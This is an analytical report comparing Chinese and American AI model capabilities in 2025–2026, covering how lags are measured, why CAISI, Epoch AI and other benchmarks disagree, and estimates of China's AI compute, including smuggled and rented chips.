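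Comparing the follower with a fitted trend line reduces this dependence on individual releases. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 ECI points a year. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3, which the trend line reached around 10 February. Interpolating between the nearest American models gives 18 February, so both methods put the lag at about five months. A trend line is less useful when the pace of progress changes. The frontier had risen by only 6 points a year before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

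That change of speed also affects how a gap in points converts to months. A six-month lag equaled 3 points at the old rate and equals 7 at the new one. American models could therefore pull further ahead in points while the lag in months stayed the same.

### How uncertain a lag is

Epoch AI gives each score a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In the table from the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2's interval runs from 141.0 to 147.2. Repeating the calculation with the top of the range puts the matching date in early June 2025, between o3 and xAI's Grok 4, for a lag of about six months. The bottom of the range falls between o1-mini and o1, using their scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which puts the matching date in November 2024 and the lag at just over 12 months. An estimate of eight months is therefore consistent with a lag of anywhere from about six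 months to just over 12.

The low and high ends of Kimi K3's interval, 154.7 and 159.7, correspond to lags of about seven and four months. Ranges calculated this way are somewhat too wide in some cases and too narrow in others, because they omit the uncertainty in the American scores and the errors that the two countries' models share.

Scores also change after publication. When Epoch AI refitted the index with newer results, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5. Its lag fell only from eight months to seven and a half, because the American frontier had risen through that range within a few weeks. Where the frontier was nearly flat, as from August to October 2025, an equally small revision can lengthen or shorten the lag by two months.

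The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has "caught up". Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026, which is relevant because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. It refitted the index many times on randomly resampled scores, and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the refits. Under this rule, the average lag was four months. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, the same data give six months. Dividing the average score gap of 8 points by the frontier's gain of 14 points a year gives about seven months. A forecaster who compares a lag of four months from one source with seven from another may be looking at a difference in rules.

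### Looking backward and looking forward

All these lags are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. A forecast of parity requires the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both countries advance at the same speed.

Epoch AI's September table can be used to compare how far behind China was with how long it then took to catch up. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the best Chinese model matched the American frontier of early April, so China was four months behind. No Chinese model equalled GPT-5 until Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in April 2026, eight months later. A prediction based on the backward-looking lag would have been half the actual time.

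The lag in months can also overstate how long China will take to catch up. China was seven months behind when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed that model six months later. China was again about seven months behind when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, and Kimi K3 passed it a little over five months later. Chinese laboratories lost ground in the second half of 2025 and regained some of it in the first half of 2026.

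A forward-looking lag can be measured only after a Chinese model has overtaken the American one. As of 1 September 2026, no Chinese model had reached the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. An average of the known lags leaves out such unfinished cases, some of which may turn out to be long.

### How the gap has moved since 2023

Epoch AI has the longest series of estimates of the gap in months. For each day since 2023, its researchers take the best Chinese score so far and find the last time the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. This method gives the average lag of seven months for 2023 to 2025. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which was then eight months old.

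Interpolating from the September 2026 scores extends the comparison by eight months. The table lists each Chinese model that set a new national record, beginning with DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column gives the lag just before the next record.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | American frontier had this score in | Lag at release (months) | Lag before next record (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
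| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | mid-April 2025 | 8 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | late June 2025 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | late July 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | mid-October 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | mid-October 2025 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | late November 2025 | 6 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | mid-February 2026 | 5 | 6 (on 1 September) |

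The lag falls when a Chinese laboratory releases a better model and then grows until the next one, so estimates published a few weeks apart can differ by two or three months without either being wrong. The daily lag averaged about seven months from January to August 2026, the same as Epoch AI's average for the previous three years. But it fell during that period, from about nine months in January to between five and six and a half after Kimi K3 came out in mid-July. Eight months is a short period, and much of the decline came from two models, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3.

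Some well-informed people in China put the lag lower. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. The lag on the ECI was 14 months or less before the breakthrough, which is shorter than Zhang's figure, but it has been longer than his figure since. Zhang did not name a measure, and counting the time between the releases of a Chinese model and the most similar American one often gives a shorter lag than averaging over every day.

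Stanford HAI's series uses Arena scores. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. Arena voters prefer a model with a 300-point lead 85 per cent of the time. By February 2025 the lead had shrunk to five points, with OpenAI's o1 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400, which gives o1 a win rate of 51 per cent. Stanford HAI writes in one place that DeepSeek "matched" the top American models and in another that it "surpassed" them, but by its own figures R1 stayed slightly behind. The lead then grew to 39 points by March 2026.

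Bloomberg Intelligence's series shows the most dramatic narrowing in 2026, with the US lead falling from 15 per cent early in the year to 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The news spread within a day, reaching Spanish-speaking readers through 14ymedio's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026). Single releases explain much of the change. The Next Web links the drop from 9 to 6 per cent in June to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which led a global ranking for coding by AI agents. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, though close to the best model, and three of the top 15 were Chinese. The analyst in charge, Robert Lea, described DeepSeek's performance as comparable to that of the leading American systems but warned that such rankings change.

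All these series show a much smaller gap than in 2023, but they differ on when it was smallest. Bloomberg Intelligence recorded its smallest gap in the autumn of 2026. On Arena, the gap was 5 points in February 2025 and 13 in August 2026. The shortest lag in Epoch AI's series also fits the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. A trend line that starts in early 2025 will therefore have a very different slope from one that starts in 2023 or in January 2026.

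Testers can disagree about the gap even for the same month. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and found the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### Standings at the end of 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn. Two of the four measures below include results from after the first of these releases.

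| Measure | Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Kimi K3, 1488 | 39 points, or a 56 per cent win rate |
| Artificial Analysis index | Early December | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 points, or 28 per cent |
| LiveBench | Early October | An Anthropic model, 83.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 81.1 | 2.3 points, or 3 per cent |
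| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1 September | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5 points, or about six months |

On Arena, the gap was 39 points in both March and November. Chinese models came close to American ones in the summer, but American releases in the autumn widened the gap again.

The record low of 3 per cent dates from before the autumn releases, so it is out of date. It is also about a tenth of the 28 per cent gap on the Artificial Analysis index. Part of the difference comes from the S-shaped curve, because the leader scores 83 on one scale and 65 on the other. If each index behaved like a single benchmark in the ECI's equation, with equal slopes, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index would still be nearly five times as large. The rest of the difference must come from the choice of tests and models, and from the two months between the readings.

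Chinese and American models can differ far more in price than in points. An undated ranking by Arena of the best models at each price gives Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash 1,475 points and Claude Fable 5 1,506, which means that voters prefer the American model 54 per cent of the time. Fable 5 costs $40 per million tokens, the fragments of words by which companies charge, while GLM-5.3 Flash costs 21 cents, making Fable 5 about 190 times as expensive. This supports forecasts that Chinese models will spread widely, but it provides little evidence about the hardest tasks, which most voters never set.

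The lag in months is harder to update, because new American models do not affect it as they affect scores. A better model from Anthropic widens the score gap the same day but does not change the backward-looking lag, which depends only on when American models passed China's current level. They passed Kimi K3's level in mid-February 2026, so by early December the lag on the ECI could be no more than about nine and a half months on the central estimates, however good the autumn's American models are. It will be shorter if Kimi K3.1 Pro or another recent Chinese model scores higher than Kimi K3.

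## Why measurements of the same models disagree

Published gaps differ partly because of how testers convert scores into months, but much of the disagreement arises earlier, when they choose the tasks, set the conditions and decide which models to include. For example, results differed widely for two Chinese models released in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Kimi K3 in July.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

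According to DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then about two months old. On 1 May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation that put the same model about eight months behind, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI also called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

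CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two are held-out, the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. The ARC-AGI-2 part is a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders can have seen. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The cyber benchmark consists of 285 difficult hacking exercises from a platform that Arizona State University developed.

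| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
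| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All fields | Combined estimate, in points | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

These scores support both answers, depending on which benchmarks are counted. On the six benchmarks other than the cyber benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 88 per cent, compared with 87 for Opus 4.6 and 92 for GPT-5.5. Those results are roughly consistent with where DeepSeek places its model. On the other three, V4 Pro averages 41 per cent, compared with 56 for Opus 4.6 and 76 for GPT-5.5.

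CAISI combined the results using the simplest form of item response theory, with equal weight for each of the five fields. On this scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12. (CAISI has since described its scale as a factor of ten for every 400 points, which gives about 14.) If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 90 per cent of the time, the same lead raises the success rate only to 99 per cent.

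The odds ratios on individual benchmarks are mostly smaller than the combined estimate. On PortBench, for instance, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about four and a half times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A benchmark average includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that both nearly always fail, and these make the models look more alike. The combined estimate instead compares them on tasks of equal difficulty.

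### Kimi K3: level or five months behind

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented the American lead as gone, but added that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that could restore some of it. Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

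These claims had some basis. On Arena's ranking for web page design, Kimi K3 had 1,679 points and Claude Fable 5 had 1,631, which means voters would prefer the Chinese model in about 57 of every 100 comparisons. Counterpoint Research reported that Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 used that index to calculate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

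The same analyst then repeated the calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 estimated one from early benchmark results. The estimate was 155.5, which gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's score, published later in the summer, was slightly higher, but the lag was still about five months.

Some of the difference comes from hard mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, Epoch AI found that the Chinese model solved about 39 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. Kimi K3 was much stronger in programming. scaling01 places it alongside Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

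CAISI has not published an overall lag for Kimi K3, but it tested the model's hacking skills with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

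The evidence supports a lag of about five months in overall ability better than a lag of a few weeks. The blogger thezvi similarly estimated a lag of at least four months in *On Kimi K3*, with a best guess of six. The high rankings were accurate for the tasks they covered but did not last.

### The choice of benchmarks

Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose for Kimi K3, 12 test vision, 12 test agent tasks, eight test coding and three test knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 points out that none covers cyber skills, biology or very long documents, and that they include little serious mathematics. The selection therefore leaves out the two fields in which outside testers found the model weakest. The Artificial Analysis index similarly emphasises agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58 per cent of its weight.

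CAISI's weighting of its benchmarks also affects the gap it reports. In a plain average of its nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 14 percentage points. If each field counts equally, as in CAISI's method, the lead is 20 points. That method gives the three mathematics benchmarks, where the models are nearly level, only as much combined weight as the single cyber benchmark, where the gap is largest.

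The right weighting of benchmarks depends on the purpose. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index is a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability. The ECI requires fewer judgements about weights, but the estimate for Kimi K3 was based partly on chess puzzles, which there is little commercial demand for models to solve. A reader can test how much the selection matters by removing one benchmark or field at a time and recalculating the gap. If the gap changes a great deal, the headline figure mainly reflects whatever was removed.

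### Training aimed at public tests

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train towards a public benchmark without using its questions, by building practice exercises that closely imitate its tasks, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Both raise scores more than they raise ability, so a follower that relies on them more than the leader does will seem closer than it is.

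One way to detect this is to compare public tests with private ones. In *How far behind are open models*, from spring 2026, the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark set target scores, usually five percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks. They then measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each target. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The results for Chinese open models alone were almost the same.

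All three benchmarks that the team classed as reasoning tests are private, so the larger gap on private benchmarks may partly reflect the subject tested, not just whether the questions are public. OpenAI also had access to some of the supposedly private FrontierMath material, which could inflate American scores.

Another way is to give models a new edition of an old test. The blogger gleech compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Chinese models' scores fell by an average of 21 per cent and Western models' by 10 per cent, although human contestants found the 2025 edition no harder. This evidence is weak, because a gap this large would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time if the two groups did not really differ. Test results from two other organisations showed a smaller difference. In one set, scores fell by 19 per cent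 for Chinese models and 16 per cent for Western models, and in the other there was almost no difference between the groups. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

CAISI's two software benchmarks are poor evidence of contamination, unless OpenAI also trained its small model, GPT-5.4 mini, towards public tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on the public benchmark and 44 per cent on the held-out one, PortBench, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 81 to 78. But GPT-5.4 mini fell about as much as DeepSeek, from 73 to 41. PortBench may simply be harder, in which case any weaker model would do badly on it. The cyber benchmark is not held-out, so secrecy cannot explain the result there.

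The same pattern had already appeared in scores that CAISI reported in December 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Both tests are public, so the wider gap on Cybench again has more to do with the kind of task than with who could see the questions.

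### Tests that are too easy or too hard

When models get nearly every question right, a handful of ambiguous questions can decide their order. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, every model scored between 90 and 100 per cent, including the small GPT-5.4 mini. In Moonshot AI's own documentation for Kimi K3, six models scored between 91.0 and 94.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.8.

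A ceiling of this kind makes the gap look smaller and can hide it entirely. The usual sign is that models from different generations score nearly the same. A harder test in the same subject shows whether they really are equal, as FrontierMath did for Kimi K3.

A test can also be too hard to measure how far behind a model is. Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 for taking full control of a program shows that it is behind, but a model that almost succeeded every time would have the same score as one that made no progress.

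### Limits on tokens, tools and hosting

Most current models do better when they can use more tokens on a problem. Moonshot ran all of its Kimi K3 benchmarks at maximum effort, and thezvi reports that this typically took many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used on similar tests. CAISI limited every model to a million tokens, weighted by type, on PortBench and the cyber benchmark, and to half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. A limit widens the gap in scores if the follower needs more tokens than the leader to reach the same answer. Without a limit, the gap is narrower, and part of the difference shows up in the cost of running the models instead.

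Scores also depend on the software used to run the models. CAISI ran all models in the same basic agent program, which puts them on equal terms but may understate their abilities. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits. Some developers instead use more elaborate setups. gleech found that Moonshot's published results in late 2025 came from a mode in which eight copies of the model worked in parallel and a ninth combined their answers, which customers could not easily reproduce.

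Hosting can also distort scores. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on another company's servers, where a faulty installation can lower the scores without anyone noticing. The WeirdML team warns that this could exaggerate the gap between American and Chinese models, especially on private benchmarks.

In the joint cyber tests, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that make American models refuse dangerous requests. This is reasonable for measuring what the models can do, but the public versions have those safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what an ordinary user can get from the American models and from Kimi K3 is therefore smaller than the gap measured in the tests.

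Scores reported at several token limits are the best evidence on all these points. If the trailing model's score is still rising at the highest limit and the leading model's has levelled off, part of the gap is due to the limit.

### Distillation

Distillation is a different kind of problem because it changes the model, not just the measurement. A model that has learned to write good code from Claude's answers can write good code, so its score is not false. But the score gives forecasters a poor guide to what the developer could have achieved alone, or could achieve if American companies cut off access.

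The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. It singles out distillation because that plausibly has a large effect and American companies could do something about it.

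Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how large the effect of distillation is. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but clearly does not explain most of it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, also doubts that distillation can account for the model's performance, even though he now works at OpenAI, a competitor. scaling01 observed that Chinese laboratories' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American laboratories' scores since around the autumn of 2025, and lists distillation as one possible cause. Other possible causes are that following is easier than leading, and that developers can train models for the skills the index tests.

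Uneven scores may be a sign of distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers. American models refuse many hacking requests, so they provide few answers for a competitor to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tests. Refusals can't fully explain Kimi K3's lag, because it was also far behind in advanced mathematics, where American models have no such reason to refuse. Another possible reason for the weak cyber scores is that Moonshot put little hacking material in the training data.

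Similar writing style is another clue that one model was trained on another's outputs. gleech cites an analysis in which a Kimi model's style was closer to Claude's than to that of the model it was built from. But style is weak evidence of how much ability the model gained that way. Estimating that requires comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the American outputs, which only the developer can do.

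### Unreleased American models

The July rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos. scaling01 estimated Mythos's ECI score at 161, about a point above Fable 5 and at least five points above Kimi K3 on the figures then available. Including Mythos would have widened the score gap slightly without changing the backward-looking lag.

The lag changes if the analyst dates models from completion instead of release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos six weeks before the company announced it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable 5 came out 114 days after Mythos finished training, and that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days. If Chinese laboratories release their models within a few weeks of finishing them, release dates make those models look closer to American ones than they are. scaling01 thinks longer American safety testing could add about a month to the lag. A delay as long as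 Fable 5's would add nearly four months, minus the time the Chinese developer took to release its own model.

Developers sometimes publish the relevant dates in the safety documents that accompany a release, so an analyst can often correct an estimate afterwards. The correction has to cover both countries, because Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released.

### Model size and cost

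Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of Cursor, a maker of coding software, that some of the Claude Opus and GPT models Kimi K3 outscored may have about 1.5 trillion. If so, Moonshot caught up with them partly by building a larger model, and it is further behind in efficiency than in capability. thezvi adds that Moonshot will not soon be able to make another such jump in size. American companies rarely disclose the size of their models, so this argument rests largely on inference. The figure of 10 trillion parameters for Mythos, for example, is a rumour.

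Comparing models of similar cost can also favour China. CAISI found only one American model similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro in price and ability, GPT-5.4 mini, and its combined score was slightly lower (749 against 800). DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Price per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Gleech points out that a model that costs a fifth as much per token but uses six times as many is more expensive. A tester quoted by thezvi found that Kimi K3 cost more to run than Fable 5 on a set of word puzzles, despite its lower list price. The useful figure is the cost per task solved. CAISI's comparison comes close, but it includes only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of each model's failures.

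### How far to trust CAISI

Critics have two good reasons to be wary of CAISI's result. First, outsiders cannot check PortBench, because CAISI has kept the tasks private and, in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, only promised a detailed description. Second, CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on chips. For these reasons, its finding that American models lead would not persuade many people in Beijing. A Chinese government laboratory could choose different tasks and might well find a smaller gap.

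CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them for their results. It also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. These steps rule out some errors, but tests chosen in advance can still favour one side. GPQA-Diamond also consists of single questions, so the matching score shows that the model was working properly but not that CAISI's agent software suited it. That software mattered most on PortBench and the cyber benchmark, where DeepSeek's model did badly.

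With the five fields weighted equally, dropping PortBench, which nobody else can run, reduces GPT-5.5's average lead from 20 percentage points to 17, so the conclusion does not depend on that test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, owns ARC-AGI-2 and publishes its own results. A commenter on the WeirdML team's article noted that the foundation's scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are about six points higher than CAISI's. CAISI averages the tasks differently, but there is no sign here that it inflated the American models' scores.

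Other testers' results also fit a long lag better than a short one. On the ECI, the best Chinese model of April 2026 was six months behind. UK AISI, in results that thezvi quotes, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far in the simulated network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best American model at such tasks when it came out. The WeirdML team estimated a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks. CAISI's figure of eight months could easily be two months too high or too low, but DeepSeek's own results understate the gap.

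### A checklist for any claimed gap

- Find out who ran the tests, who chose them, and whether the choice came before the results.
- Look for fields that are missing, and recalculate the gap without the benchmark that affects it most.
- Compare public tests with held-out or newer ones in the same subject, and see how a weaker American model does on both.
- Give little weight to a test on which models of different generations all score above 90 per cent, or all score close to zero.
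- Check whether the models had the same token limits, tools and safeguards, and whether the tester could reproduce a published score.
- See whether the dates refer to release or to completion, and which known models the comparison leaves out.
- Ask for the cost of each solved task if the claim concerns use and not only peak ability.
- Treat a lag that depends on distillation as a measure of current ability, and estimate separately what would happen if access to American models ended.

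## Counting the compute each side has and will have

Anthropic and Lin Junyang both say a shortage of compute is the main thing holding Chinese laboratories back. Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a full count of its country's AI chips that outsiders can check, so analysts estimate the totals from company accounts, customs records, court cases and press reports.

### How to estimate a country's compute

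Analysts count the chips of each type and convert them to a common unit:

compute = n₁p₁u₁ + n₂p₂u₂ + …

Here n is the number of chips of one type, p is that chip's speed as a fraction of a reference chip's, and u is the share of those chips in use. The reference chip is usually Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, so compute is counted in H100-equivalents (H100e). For example, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. Each performs about 15 per cent as many operations per second as an H100, so together they count as 224,000 H100e.

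The unit measures only arithmetic speed. An H20 moves data in and out of memory so fast that it may beat an H100 at running finished models, although it is much worse at training new ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that includes memory and communication between chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, goes through every channel by which Chinese companies get chips.

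| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Accounts of listed companies |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases, press investigations |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Tenders, press reports, assumptions |
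| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and designed most of these chips specifically for China. The number of Chinese-made chips is also fairly well documented, though their speed is less certain. Smuggling and renting make up more than half of the total, and the companies involved have reasons to hide both.

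The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The true number would lie at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, a range of about 2.2 to 4 million is more realistic. ChinaTalk is confident only that its number is right to within a factor of ten.

Two checks suggest the estimate is closer than that. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the compute China needs to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with the 1.8 million total for ChinaTalk's three channels for chips inside China.

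ChinaTalk in effect sets u at 1, since it makes no deduction for chips that have burned out. It also takes Chinese chips at their advertised speed. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is advertised as 77 per cent as fast as an H100, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by DeepSeek that put it at about 60 per cent. If all of Huawei's chips fall short to the same degree, the Chinese total drops by about 150,000 H100e, or 5 per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggled and rented chips.

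### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher than ChinaTalk does, at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted from legitimate buyers, which came to 282,000 H100e, half of them from the Supermicro case. They then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling.

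The allowance for undetected smuggling is largely a guess. If investigators catch 80 per cent of the trade, the true total is 1.25 times what they have found, and if they catch 10 per cent, it is ten times as much. Epoch AI considered that range and chose a middle value of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a central estimate of 530,000.

For the other estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each sells, and got 700,000. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

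Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

Smuggling also seems to have grown. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, which would be around a tenth of the training compute the country acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, many of them from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

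### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies rent about a million H100 equivalents abroad depends most on one cluster, which Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is based on the assumption that Chinese companies could be using much of the compute that American laboratories do not rent. This is hard to believe, but no published figure rules it out.

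Analysts also disagree about whether rented chips suit large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, because sending data between countries causes delays. But Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. If that is right, rented chips help train the models that forecasters compare, and leaving them out of China's compute total would make Chinese laboratories look more efficient than they are.

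### Totals for the two countries

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The world total was roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the same shares applied then, the United States had about 14 million and China about 2 million.

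The American total is probably accurate to within a million or so. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about 5 per cent, and an error of that size would change the American total by 0.7 million. The ratio between the two countries is much less certain because it depends on which Chinese chips an analyst includes.

| Chips counted for China | Chinese total (H100e) | American total as a multiple of it |
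|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.4 million (1.0–1.7 million) | 11 (9–15) |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million (1.1–3.0 million) | 8 (5–13) |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 5 (3–8) |

These multiples combine ChinaTalk's estimates with Epoch AI's figure for the American share. They don't include any chips in the United States that Chinese companies rent. Counting those chips would lower the last ratio slightly.

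Counting by owner gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI later added to its data. Including them would add about three percentage points, bringing the share to around 8 per cent.

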